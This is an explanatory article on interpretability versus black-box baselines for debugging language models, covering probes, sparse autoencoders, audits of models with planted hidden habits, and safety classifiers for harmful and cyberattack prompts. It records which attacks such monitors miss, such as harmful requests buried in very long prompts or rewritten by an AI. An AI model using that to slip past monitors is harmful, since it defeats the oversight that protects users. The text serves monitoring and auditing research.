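# Interpretability Methods versus Black-Box Baselines for Debugging AI Models

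## Debugging tasks and the tools being compared

Debugging an AI model means finding out why a trained model behaves wrongly and fixing it. A programmer can trace an error in ordinary software to the line of code that causes it, but a large language model has no such line. Its developers choose the text and the training procedure, and training then sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that produce the model's behaviour. Interpretability research tries to explain how they do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it better.

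That definition can be tested. If a tool that reads a model's internals gives understanding, an investigator with the tool should catch or repair faults that an investigator without it misses. The investigator without it can still question the model, read its transcripts, and search its training text, and most of these methods take fewer resources. Several research groups have run this comparison. Their results appear contradictory unless we account for the task each group set and the tools each side could use.

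### Five tasks

Detecting a known fault is the easiest task to score. The investigator already has labelled examples of the fault and wants a detector that flags it when it recurs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, built such a detector for prompts in which the user wants help with doing harm. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page. Most of these tasks don't involve faults, but they test the same skill.

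Finding an unknown fault is harder because the investigator has no list of what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden habits, including a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into 56 language models and let an AI investigator submit ten guesses about each model. Researchers plant faults like these so that they know the right answer. The investigator has to think of the right hypothesis as well as check it, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking was much easier.

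After finding a fault, a developer may want to trace it to its cause in the training data so that they can repair the data. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of a batch of malformed training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

A fault also has a more immediate cause, the part of the prompt that triggers it, and knowing the trigger makes it possible to predict when the fault will recur. Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The model misstated the range that the function returns in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the two parameters a and b. Their test gives a predictor the original transcript and a proposed edit, and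 asks whether the edit would change the behaviour. They count the edit as a real cause if it moved the error rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They concede that anyone who can query the model could run the edit, but defend the task as a stand-in for questions that no such experiment settles, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested without writing so.

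The last task is to remove the fault without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. The usual remedy is more training on corrected examples, but these must separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one, and they can be hard to get.

### Tools by the access they need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) classifies auditors' access to a model using terms from software security. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Activations are the numbers a network computes inside its layers while it processes an input, and gradients measure how much the output would change if one of the numbers inside the network changed slightly. Grey-box access covers anything in between. The paper adds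 its own category, outside-the-box access, which means information about how the developer built the system, including its training data.

| What the investigator needs | Tools in the studies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Questioning; prefilling; editing a prompt and asking again | Text from the model |
| Training data | Keyword search; search by similarity of meaning | Passages the model trained on |
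| Activations | Linear probe; sparse autoencoder; logit lens; activation oracle; steering | A score, a list of features, a description in words, or altered answers |
| Weights and gradients | Gradient attribution; circuit tracing | Scores for parts of the input, or a map of the computation |

In the table, prefilling means that the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue, which can draw out things that a direct question does not. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. A natural-language autoencoder is a related tool that writes a free-form description of activations. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to change what the model writes.

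Gradient attribution scores each part of an input by how much a small change in it would change the output. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, apply it to models that answer yes or no about a case with ten named fields. They take the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers and compute its gradient with respect to each field's entry in the input, which gives one number per field.

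Anyone who has a model's weights can query the model and also compute its activations and gradients, so white-box access includes black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data, and people who download a model with public weights usually lack that data.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is about the simplest tool that reads internals. Run the model on a text and record the activations at one layer and one word position as a list of numbers, x. The probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

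p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With only two activations, x = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the text as probably having the property. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b on labelled texts until p is high for those with the property and low for the rest. This is ordinary logistic regression, which needs very little computing but requires labels.

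Most studies evaluate a probe by its AUROC, which Kantamneni and colleagues define as the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. For example, three positives and two negatives make six pairs, and a classifier that ranks five of them correctly scores 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, researchers can compare two classifiers without choosing a cut-off, though anyone who deploys a classifier as an alarm must eventually choose one.

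A detector can reach a high AUROC on familiar data by relying on a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Smith and colleagues noticed that the question mark was one of the best predictors in an early version of their harm detector, because only the harmless prompts contained questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. An out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data, can expose such cues.

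### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small second network that rewrites the activations x as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder turns x into a list f of strengths, one per dictionary entry, most of them zero. A decoder then adds up the entries' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each in proportion to its strength, to rebuild the activations:

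f = g(W·x + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here W, c, b and the directions are numbers that training sets, and g turns low values into zeros. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

whose left-hand term is the reconstruction error and whose right-hand term is a penalty for using many entries, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. In the older recipe that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to improve, S adds up the strengths, which has the side effect of pushing down the strength of entries that do belong there. Smith and colleagues describe a version that counts the entries in use instead.

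Each dictionary entry is called a feature, though some researchers say "latent" because "feature" has several other meanings. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features, far more than the number of activations at the layer they describe. The dictionaries are this large because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions and can do so because few of them occur at once. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) write in *Gemma Scope* that the cost of training a full set of dictionaries limits research outside industry. They published a ready-made set for Google's Gemma 2 models, which is one reason so many experiments use that family.

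Training produces each feature as an unlabeled direction. To describe a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active, passages from each lower band of activity, and some on which it is inactive, then ask a language model what kind of text activates it. To check the description, they have the language model use it to estimate how active the feature is on new passages. The feature's interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting the average score by how often each feature is active, because a dictionary can otherwise score well even if its most frequently active features are uninterpretable.

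This procedure produces a guess about which text activates a feature, but it doesn't show how the feature affects the answer. Researchers test that with ablation, which means switching off a component and observing what changes. To ablate feature i, they replace x with x − fᵢdᵢ and run the rest of the model. If the faulty behaviour disappears, the feature contributed to it, and leaving the feature off may fix the problem.

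An SAE's dictionary may not hold the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered 9% of those features. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the SAE's training data. One built from general web text tends to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while one built from chats has it. SAEs may still be useful for debugging, since an investigator can follow a rough lead to a real fault, but failing to find a feature for a fault is weak evidence that the model doesn't have that fault.

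### Where probes and data search belong

Smith and colleagues found that SAE-based classifiers did worse at detecting harmful intent than linear probes, which take less compute. Both methods read the model's activations, so the result doesn't show whether access to a model's internals helps, although people often cite it as a defeat for interpretability. Testing that would require a black-box baseline, such as a language model that reads the same prompts and judges them.

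Samuel Marks of Anthropic disagrees in an online reply to the DeepMind team. He argues that a probe used purely as a classifier should count as a non-interpretability baseline, because someone who never looks at the direction it has found has not interpreted anything. When researchers use a probe to uncover a spurious cue, for example by reading the passages that score highest, he calls it arguably an interpretability technique. Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns whether access to a model's internals helps and the other concerns whether understanding them helps. For debugging, access is the more useful way to sort tools, because it determines who can use them. Marks's point still matters for the choice of task. A probe needs labelled examples, so it suits a fault that someone has already identified.

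Training-data search doesn't require running the model or reading its internals. Marks lists it among the baselines that turned out stronger than he expected, and concludes that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. If an SAE beats questioning the model but only matches a search of the training data, a developer who has the data gains little from the SAE, while an outside auditor who has the weights but not the data may gain a lot.

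### Uplift

Studies express a tool's value as uplift: how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it, all else equal.

uplift = score with the tool − score of the same investigator without it

Studies differ in what they use as the condition without the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator chat freely with the model, then add one tool. Karvonen and colleagues compare against a predictor that sees only the transcript. In what they call a "quiver of arrows" approach, Kantamneni and colleagues choose the best method for each task on one set of data and grade it on another, first with SAE probes among the candidates and then without them. Because the grading data plays no part in the choice, the SAE result cannot be inflated by picking whichever version happened to score best. Uplift can be negative, since an investigator may spend its effort on a false lead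 from the tool.

"All else equal" takes work to arrange, beginning with information. Zhong and colleagues give every investigator the same ten labelled answers from the model and the same two-step procedure for turning them into predictions; the only thing that varies is the extra material. They worry about what they call the elicitation confounder, where a tool seems to reveal something internal that a good question would have brought out anyway. They put the point formally. Let D be the labelled answers, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. For an ideal predictor,

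0 ≤ accuracy(D, V, W) − accuracy(D, V) ≤ √(½·I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has the rest. If the tool's output only repeats what the answers contain, the ideal predictor gains nothing. Real investigators fall short of the ideal and can gain from a convenient repetition, which is exactly how the confounder arises. They can also lose.

Methods should also be compared on equal budgets. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looking for planted bias in medical models has 15 turns and can write up to 40,000 tokens (word fragments). Each request for an interpretability readout uses two turns, which leaves fewer for questioning the model. The auditor has the tool in addition to ordinary conversation, which is realistic because almost anyone who can read a model's activations can also prompt it.

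Effort is the hardest thing to equalise when comparing tools. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites an example from Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE probes that pooled evidence from every word of a text had a visible advantage that shrank once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a bias in the opposite direction. They used their SAEs to find and remove spurious cues before fitting the linear probes, which helped the probes outperform the SAEs. A weak result may also reflect clumsy use of a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered their SAE output and tuned their tools on 12 reserved models before running the full comparison. Even so, limits on turns or tokens do not account for the resources spent building a tool, and an SAE can take a lot of compute to train before it is first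 used.

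## Classifier benchmarks: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Training an SAE is worthwhile only if the SAE does some job better than a tool that takes less compute. In 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had put much of its effort into SAEs, looked for such a job. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as telling whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible. They wanted a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other researchers cared about, and where SAEs might do better than other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with an out-of-distribution test.

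### DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment

The harmful training prompts came from the public HarmBench collection, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. To make the two harder to tell apart, the team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are framings or strings of text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also put some prompts inside an innocent instruction, such as a request to count the words in the text, so that alarming words no longer implied a harmful request. A prompt kept its "harmful" label even if the jailbreak worked.

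The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. The out-of-distribution set had 3,850 examples, drawn from AdvBench (a collection of harmful requests), an internal set of chats, and OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that sound toxic. It also included jailbreaks and innocent instructions that did not appear in training. The team kept the weaker jailbreaks for the training set to make the test harder.

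A dense linear probe, which uses every activation at layer 20, reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 out of distribution. At 0.999, the probe ranks about one in a thousand pairs of positive and negative prompts in the wrong order, so an SAE could improve on it only slightly.

The SAE probes did not match the dense probe. The simplest SAE probe uses the strength of a single feature as its score, and these single-feature probes could not fit even the training set well. The team then fitted linear classifiers to k features, with k between 2 and 50. They chose the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, or selected them by penalised regression, with similar results. With five or more features, the probes came close to the dense probe on in-distribution data. On the out-of-distribution set they did distinctly worse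 while the dense probe held up, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team suspected that their own SAEs might be part of the problem. The SAEs they had released for the chat model were trained on its activations over general text formatted as user prompts, which included none of the model's own replies. So they trained new SAEs on real chats, and separately fine-tuned the old ones on chats. Both changes helped by about the same amount, and the fine-tuned SAEs closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Neither resetting some features before fine-tuning nor adding the probe's own prompts to the SAE's training data made a detectable difference. The team acknowledged that their set-up may be too noisy to detect small effects.

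Part of the gap comes from information that the SAE discards. The team measured this loss by fitting linear probes to the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. The score fell by 0.0009 on the training data and 0.0018 on the test data, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. The reconstruction therefore preserves nearly all the information the probe uses on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the 0.048 drop raises the share of misordered pairs from one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

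### Why fewer features did not generalise better

A probe can fit its training data by learning the real signal, spurious cues, or noise specific to the training examples. Noise matters little when there is enough data, and both the dense probes and the larger sparse ones were almost perfect on held-out examples from the same sources as the training data. The difference in their out-of-distribution performance therefore depends on how much each relied on spurious cues.

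Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to rely less on accidental patterns than dense probes do. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple logical combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have a feature or a small cluster of features for each. A probe limited to a few features would then select the ones for those concepts and have none left for the subtler accidental patterns that a dense probe could exploit.

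They offered four explanations for the failure and guessed that more than one applies:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, so even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The label may also depend on the labellers' values, although it is then surprising that the linear probe generalised so well.
- The basic concepts may exist in the model, but the SAE may have learned distorted versions of them.
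- Some of the concepts may be missing from the dictionary, which forces the probe to approximate them with whatever features it has.
- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as real ones, so limiting the number of features does nothing to favour the real ones.

Better training might repair distorted or missing features, but if harmful intent does not break down into simple parts, the problem lies with the method.

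One possible remedy for spurious cues is to read the feature descriptions and delete the suspicious features before fitting the probe. The team had in effect already done this by using the SAEs to remove cues such as the question mark from the data. They admitted that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", though they thought they could have found the cues without SAEs given more time. The dense probe that scored 0.999 was therefore fitted to data that an SAE had helped to clean.

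One reader of the team's post made the more basic objection that each SAE feature is itself a linear probe, apart from the step that turns low values into zeros. SAE training sets the feature's direction without labels, while a dense probe can use labels to choose among all possible directions, so we shouldn't expect any single feature to beat the probe on data like its training data. The reader added that an SAE might have found the model's own notion of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. Such a feature would score worse on the benchmark but better predict what the model will do.

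Marks made a related argument to Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team. Nanda argued that a crisp and complete decomposition of activations into concepts should have done better on this test. Marks replied that even a perfect decomposition might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than dense ones. Smith and colleagues wrote that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win. If Marks is right, the experiment is weak evidence about how faithfully SAEs describe a model, but still good evidence against using them as detectors when labels are available.

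### A wider test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, which reduces the risk that the results come from one task poorly suited to SAEs, as harmful intent might be. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their baselines were five classifiers fitted to raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples.

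With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes to the options can lower the score because one that leads on the validation data by luck may be chosen over a method that would have done better on the test data.

The researchers expected little from SAEs when data was plentiful, but hoped that a ready-made list of concepts would help when the data was poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any setting, even though the selection procedure chose them for as many as 40 tasks in some conditions.

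They also changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating it, and logistic regression generalised better than an SAE probe. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature that seemed to represent the phrase scored 0.99 on English test sentences but 0.64 on the same sentences translated into French. Across 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version of the phrase and not active at all on the French.

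This case helps decide between DeepMind's explanations. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank each probe's features by relevance, then dropped the ones that looked spurious. This raised the out-of-distribution score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the score had fallen when the data changed. They concluded that the relevant features themselves did not carry over to new data, and that spurious features were not the main problem.

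The study's two lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, were more hopeful at first. They gave an earlier post the title "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!", which they later withdrew. In a second post, they explained that SAE probes had seemed to win on some noisy datasets only because their comparison took the best score on the test data. When they had to choose a method using validation data instead, they could not reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better, and the early gains disappeared.

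Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. SAEs became much better at reconstructing activations over the same period, but this did little to improve probing.

### Results in favour of SAE probes

In 2024, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. They took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and fitted a classifier to those maximums. This lets the classifier use evidence scattered through a long prompt, whereas a probe at the last word depends on the model having gathered the evidence there.

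The comparison was less even than it looks. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic's baseline took the maximum of each raw activation in the same way. That suits SAE features, which are zero unless something specific is present, but a single raw activation usually has no meaning of its own, and its maximum is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, an attention probe, which learns where in the prompt to look as well as what to look for:

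score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ holds the activations at word position t. The vector v scores each position for the property, and q sets how much weight each position gets.

They tested this on 60 tasks. SAE probes that used only the last word beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. SAE probes that took the maximum over the whole prompt beat last-word baselines on 19.6% of tasks, but only 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole prompt. Anthropic's biology task may be one of the few where SAEs do win, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic did not release its data. Smith and colleagues found that using the whole prompt helped only slightly on their task, probably because Gemma gathers the evidence of harmful intent at the marker that ends the user's message.

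Two other results favour SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, found that SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations when little compute was available at the time of use. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, built a detector of personal information for the Japanese firm Rakuten, which had to learn from synthetic examples and then work on real customer data. Goodfire reports that SAE probes handled that change better than the alternatives, and Rakuten deployed them. The result comes from the vendor, but it is a counter-example to the failure of DeepMind's SAEs to generalise to new data.

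### Dictionaries with random parts

A good score for a single feature may also be less informative than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues trained standard SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and others in which part of the dictionary stayed at or near random values. In one version the decoder's directions stayed random, and in another they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In a third, the encoder's directions, which determine the texts that activate each feature, stayed random.

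The researchers tested a range of concepts, such as a text's language, its sentiment or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, they picked the single feature that best separated the examples and measured its accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 and the restricted ones 0.69. At one setting, the version with random decoder directions matched the trained SAE at 0.70, and the version with a random encoder reached 0.65. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, enough that some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

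Each restricted SAE was only partly random, because its remaining parts were still trained on 500 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the benchmark, not a verdict on SAEs in general. It still weakens a common argument for SAEs, because finding a feature that detects a concept fairly well does not establish that the SAE has discovered a concept the model uses.

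### Probes against classifiers that see only the text

DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment had no black-box baseline, which would be a classifier that uses only the prompt. The simplest such classifiers count words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested naive Bayes, a decades-old method that scores a text by how often each of its words or short phrases appears in malicious and in benign examples. On the datasets where the paper had also tested probes, naive Bayes reached accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95 and close to those of the probes. The researchers suspected that the probes had learned surface patterns instead of any deeper notion of harm.

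Probes and text-only classifiers differ more on harder data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses XSTest, where alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless prompts. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728 there, and probes on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. Without refitting, the text classifier's score fell to 0.640 on OR-Bench, and the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they still responded in part to tone.

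DeepMind's probe scored 0.999 on a set that included OR-Bench prompts. The models differ, but the training data is the more likely reason, because DeepMind's included harmless prompts with alarming words. Probes score lower on datasets left out of training altogether. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), probes for malicious prompts averaged about 82% accuracy on unseen datasets. Moving the probe to a different word position raised its accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on another dataset.

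*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. If a model's activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce the same activations. A linear rule may then work for the combinations in its training data but fail on a new one, such as concepts 1 and 3 together after training on 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. SAEs also failed this test, but sparse coding worked. It solves for the best short list of concepts separately for each input instead of using a trained encoder.

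A language model that reads and classifies the prompt is a stronger baseline than a classifier that counts words. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six outside datasets. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Larger language models did better. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

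The probes used about a million times less compute than the judge model. A linear probe does one multiplication per activation, or several thousand per token, while a judge with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion. This saving assumes that the monitored model is running anyway, so obtaining its activations takes no extra compute. An auditor who had to run a large model just to obtain its activations would save far less.

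Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used also raised its scores noticeably, and with more examples it outscored the prompted 70-billion-weight judge. This comparison favours the probe because McKenzie and colleagues did not give the language models the same extra training. Some of the probe's errors were also easy to provoke. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but changed its rating when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

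*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a later DeepMind study, tested probes under conditions closer to those of a commercial product. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The study compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to act as judges.

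| Classifier | Overall error | Missed attacks hidden in very long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 2.04% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 2.21% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| The team's selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 3.71% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |
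| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 6.18% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |

The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts. It averages its score over the whole prompt, and a short harmful request barely changes the average over hundreds of thousands of word fragments. The selected probe instead uses the highest score in any window of ten word fragments. This fixed the problem even though its training data included no long prompts. The selected probe still missed twice as many of the AI-rewritten attacks as Flash did.

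According to one of the paper's figure captions, the probes outperform the language models, but the main results put Flash and Pro slightly ahead of the selected probe. The difference in cost is much clearer, with the language models costing more than 10,000 times as much as the probe. The team got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% or so to Flash. They caution that the error bars are wide and that the ranking of methods this close together is uncertain.

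Some researchers report larger wins for probes. In a preliminary experiment in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes beat GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini at judging whether prompts were harmful. Goodfire reports that a probe on a small model's activations scored 96% at detecting personal information, while asking the same model scored 51%. The activations evidently contained information that asking did not bring out, though better prompting might have narrowed the gap. Tillman and Mossing found that asking a model was a reasonable baseline when compute was not limited, but that probes could substantially outperform it given enough training data.

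*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes direct comparisons between probes and black-box monitors as mixed in its survey of related work. Probes did as well or better at detecting deliberately false answers to unsafe requests, where one would expect the text to mislead a monitor. McKenzie and colleagues left open whether some dangerous states show up only in activations. On prompts, where the probe and the monitor have the same text, internal access has mostly made detection faster and cheaper.

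### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening, but those results alone would not have made them change course. Other groups had found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at making a model forget dangerous knowledge and at steering its behaviour. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The clear wins for SAEs tended to be on narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing case where they beat the baselines.

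The team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for now, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still expected SAEs to help explore mysterious failures, where nobody yet has a hypothesis to fit a probe to. They urged researchers who kept working on the method to study why SAEs fail on practical tasks instead of trying to improve reconstruction scores. The team might return to this research if it saw significant progress on the core problems or a particularly promising direction. In the meantime they planned to compare models before and after training, study models with planted deception, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

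They were also impressed by how well linear probes worked, and predicted that developers could use them to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute. Google now uses probes this way in public versions of Gemini, drawing on the findings of Kramár and colleagues. Four of the eight people who signed the 2025 post, including Nanda, worked on that study, as did Engels from the 113-task comparison. Kramár and colleagues tested more than a dozen probes against the Gemini judges, and none of the probes used an SAE.

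## Finding unknown patterns in datasets and model outputs

Debugging often starts with many training examples or transcripts and no idea what is wrong with them, so there are no labels for training a probe. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help here, because they supply thousands of candidate patterns that nobody has to think of in advance. The obvious black-box baseline is a language model that reads the same texts and lists what stands out.

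### The procedure

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare two collections of text in five steps:

1. They run each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and pass its activations at layer 50 through an SAE with 65,536 features. Goodfire trained this SAE on real chats.
2. For each feature, they keep the highest strength it reaches anywhere in the text. If that is above zero, they count the feature as present.
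3. They work out the share of texts in each collection that contain the feature and subtract one share from the other. A feature present in 300 of 1,000 replies from one model and 100 of 1,000 from another has a difference of 0.2. With more than two collections, they subtract the highest share among the others, so a feature ranks high only if the target collection is unusual.
4. They take up to 200 features with the largest differences. A language model rewrites each feature's description after seeing ten texts that activate it and ten that don't.
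5. A language model condenses the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses, such as "this model asks for clarification more often". A judge, also a language model, then checks each hypothesis against every text.

The SAE can be run on a different model from the one under investigation. Jiang and colleagues used Llama to study replies from Grok-4 and GPT-5, whose activations they never saw, and they describe the method as interpreting data. An investigator needs only text that the faulty model wrote or was trained on. Judged by the access it requires, the method is a black-box tool or a form of training-data search, even though it uses a second model's activations. When it works, it shows that SAEs are useful for analysing text, but not that looking inside the faulty model helps.

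### Cues and errors in labelled data

Smith and colleagues used a simpler version of this comparison to find the question-mark cue in the data for their harm detector. They looked for the features whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and one of the best at separating the two seemed to be a feature for question marks. When they went back to the prompts, they saw that only the harmless ones contained questions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and evened them out before training.

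Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would ever have noticed the problem using linear probes alone, unless they had read the prompts by hand. Counting punctuation marks would also have exposed it, but someone would first have had to think of doing so. The researchers add that the SAE could belong to a different model, since the flaw is in the data. A developer could check a dataset using a small model with ready-made SAEs before training a larger model on it.

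Kantamneni and colleagues found labeling errors in CoLA, an established dataset that marks English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature, from a dictionary of about a million, separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76 and seemed to activate on ungrammatical text. The researchers read the sentences that activated the feature despite being labeled "grammatical", and many were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

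Three language models judged 1,000 randomly chosen sentences to estimate how many labels were bad, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. When the dataset's creators had native speakers check it, the speakers disagreed with only 13%, so some of the 25% may be the language models' mistakes.

The researchers then repeated the search with logistic regression, trained on the raw activations and the faulty labels. They listed the sentences that the classifier most confidently rated as ungrammatical but that were labelled grammatical. Most of these were mislabelled too, and "An example of these substances be tobacco" appeared in the top five of both lists.

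The SAE feature still had one advantage over logistic regression. Measured against the majority vote, it was considerably more accurate on the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, probably because SAE training uses no labels and so could not learn the label errors. The two methods were about equally accurate overall, which implies that the feature did somewhat worse on the correctly labelled sentences. It was therefore more useful for finding label errors than as a replacement for the classifier.

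The same study examined a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT-3.5 text. One feature scored 0.82 on this task. Its automatic description mentioned statistical data and measurements, but the texts that activated it showed that it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI passages were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

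They also recovered this cue without an SAE. They ran their logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, and listed the tokens that scored highest on average. Most were punctuation. Researchers describe SAE features in much the same way, and they can use this method on a probe like this classifier too.

SAEs are still more convenient. Neuronpedia, a public website, has descriptions and example texts for many published SAEs, while someone with a new probe has to collect the examples. A probe also gives a single direction that may blend several cues, whereas an SAE can separate them into different features. The descriptions need checking, though. One feature distinguished short passages from long ones perfectly and also scored about 0.99 on three news-topic classification tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it detected passage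 length, but its description was about mathematical and programming notation.

### Odd pairings within one collection

Some faults in training data are unexpected pairings, such as a style that always accompanies a topic. Jiang and colleagues search for these by measuring how much more often two features occur in the same text than chance would predict:

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

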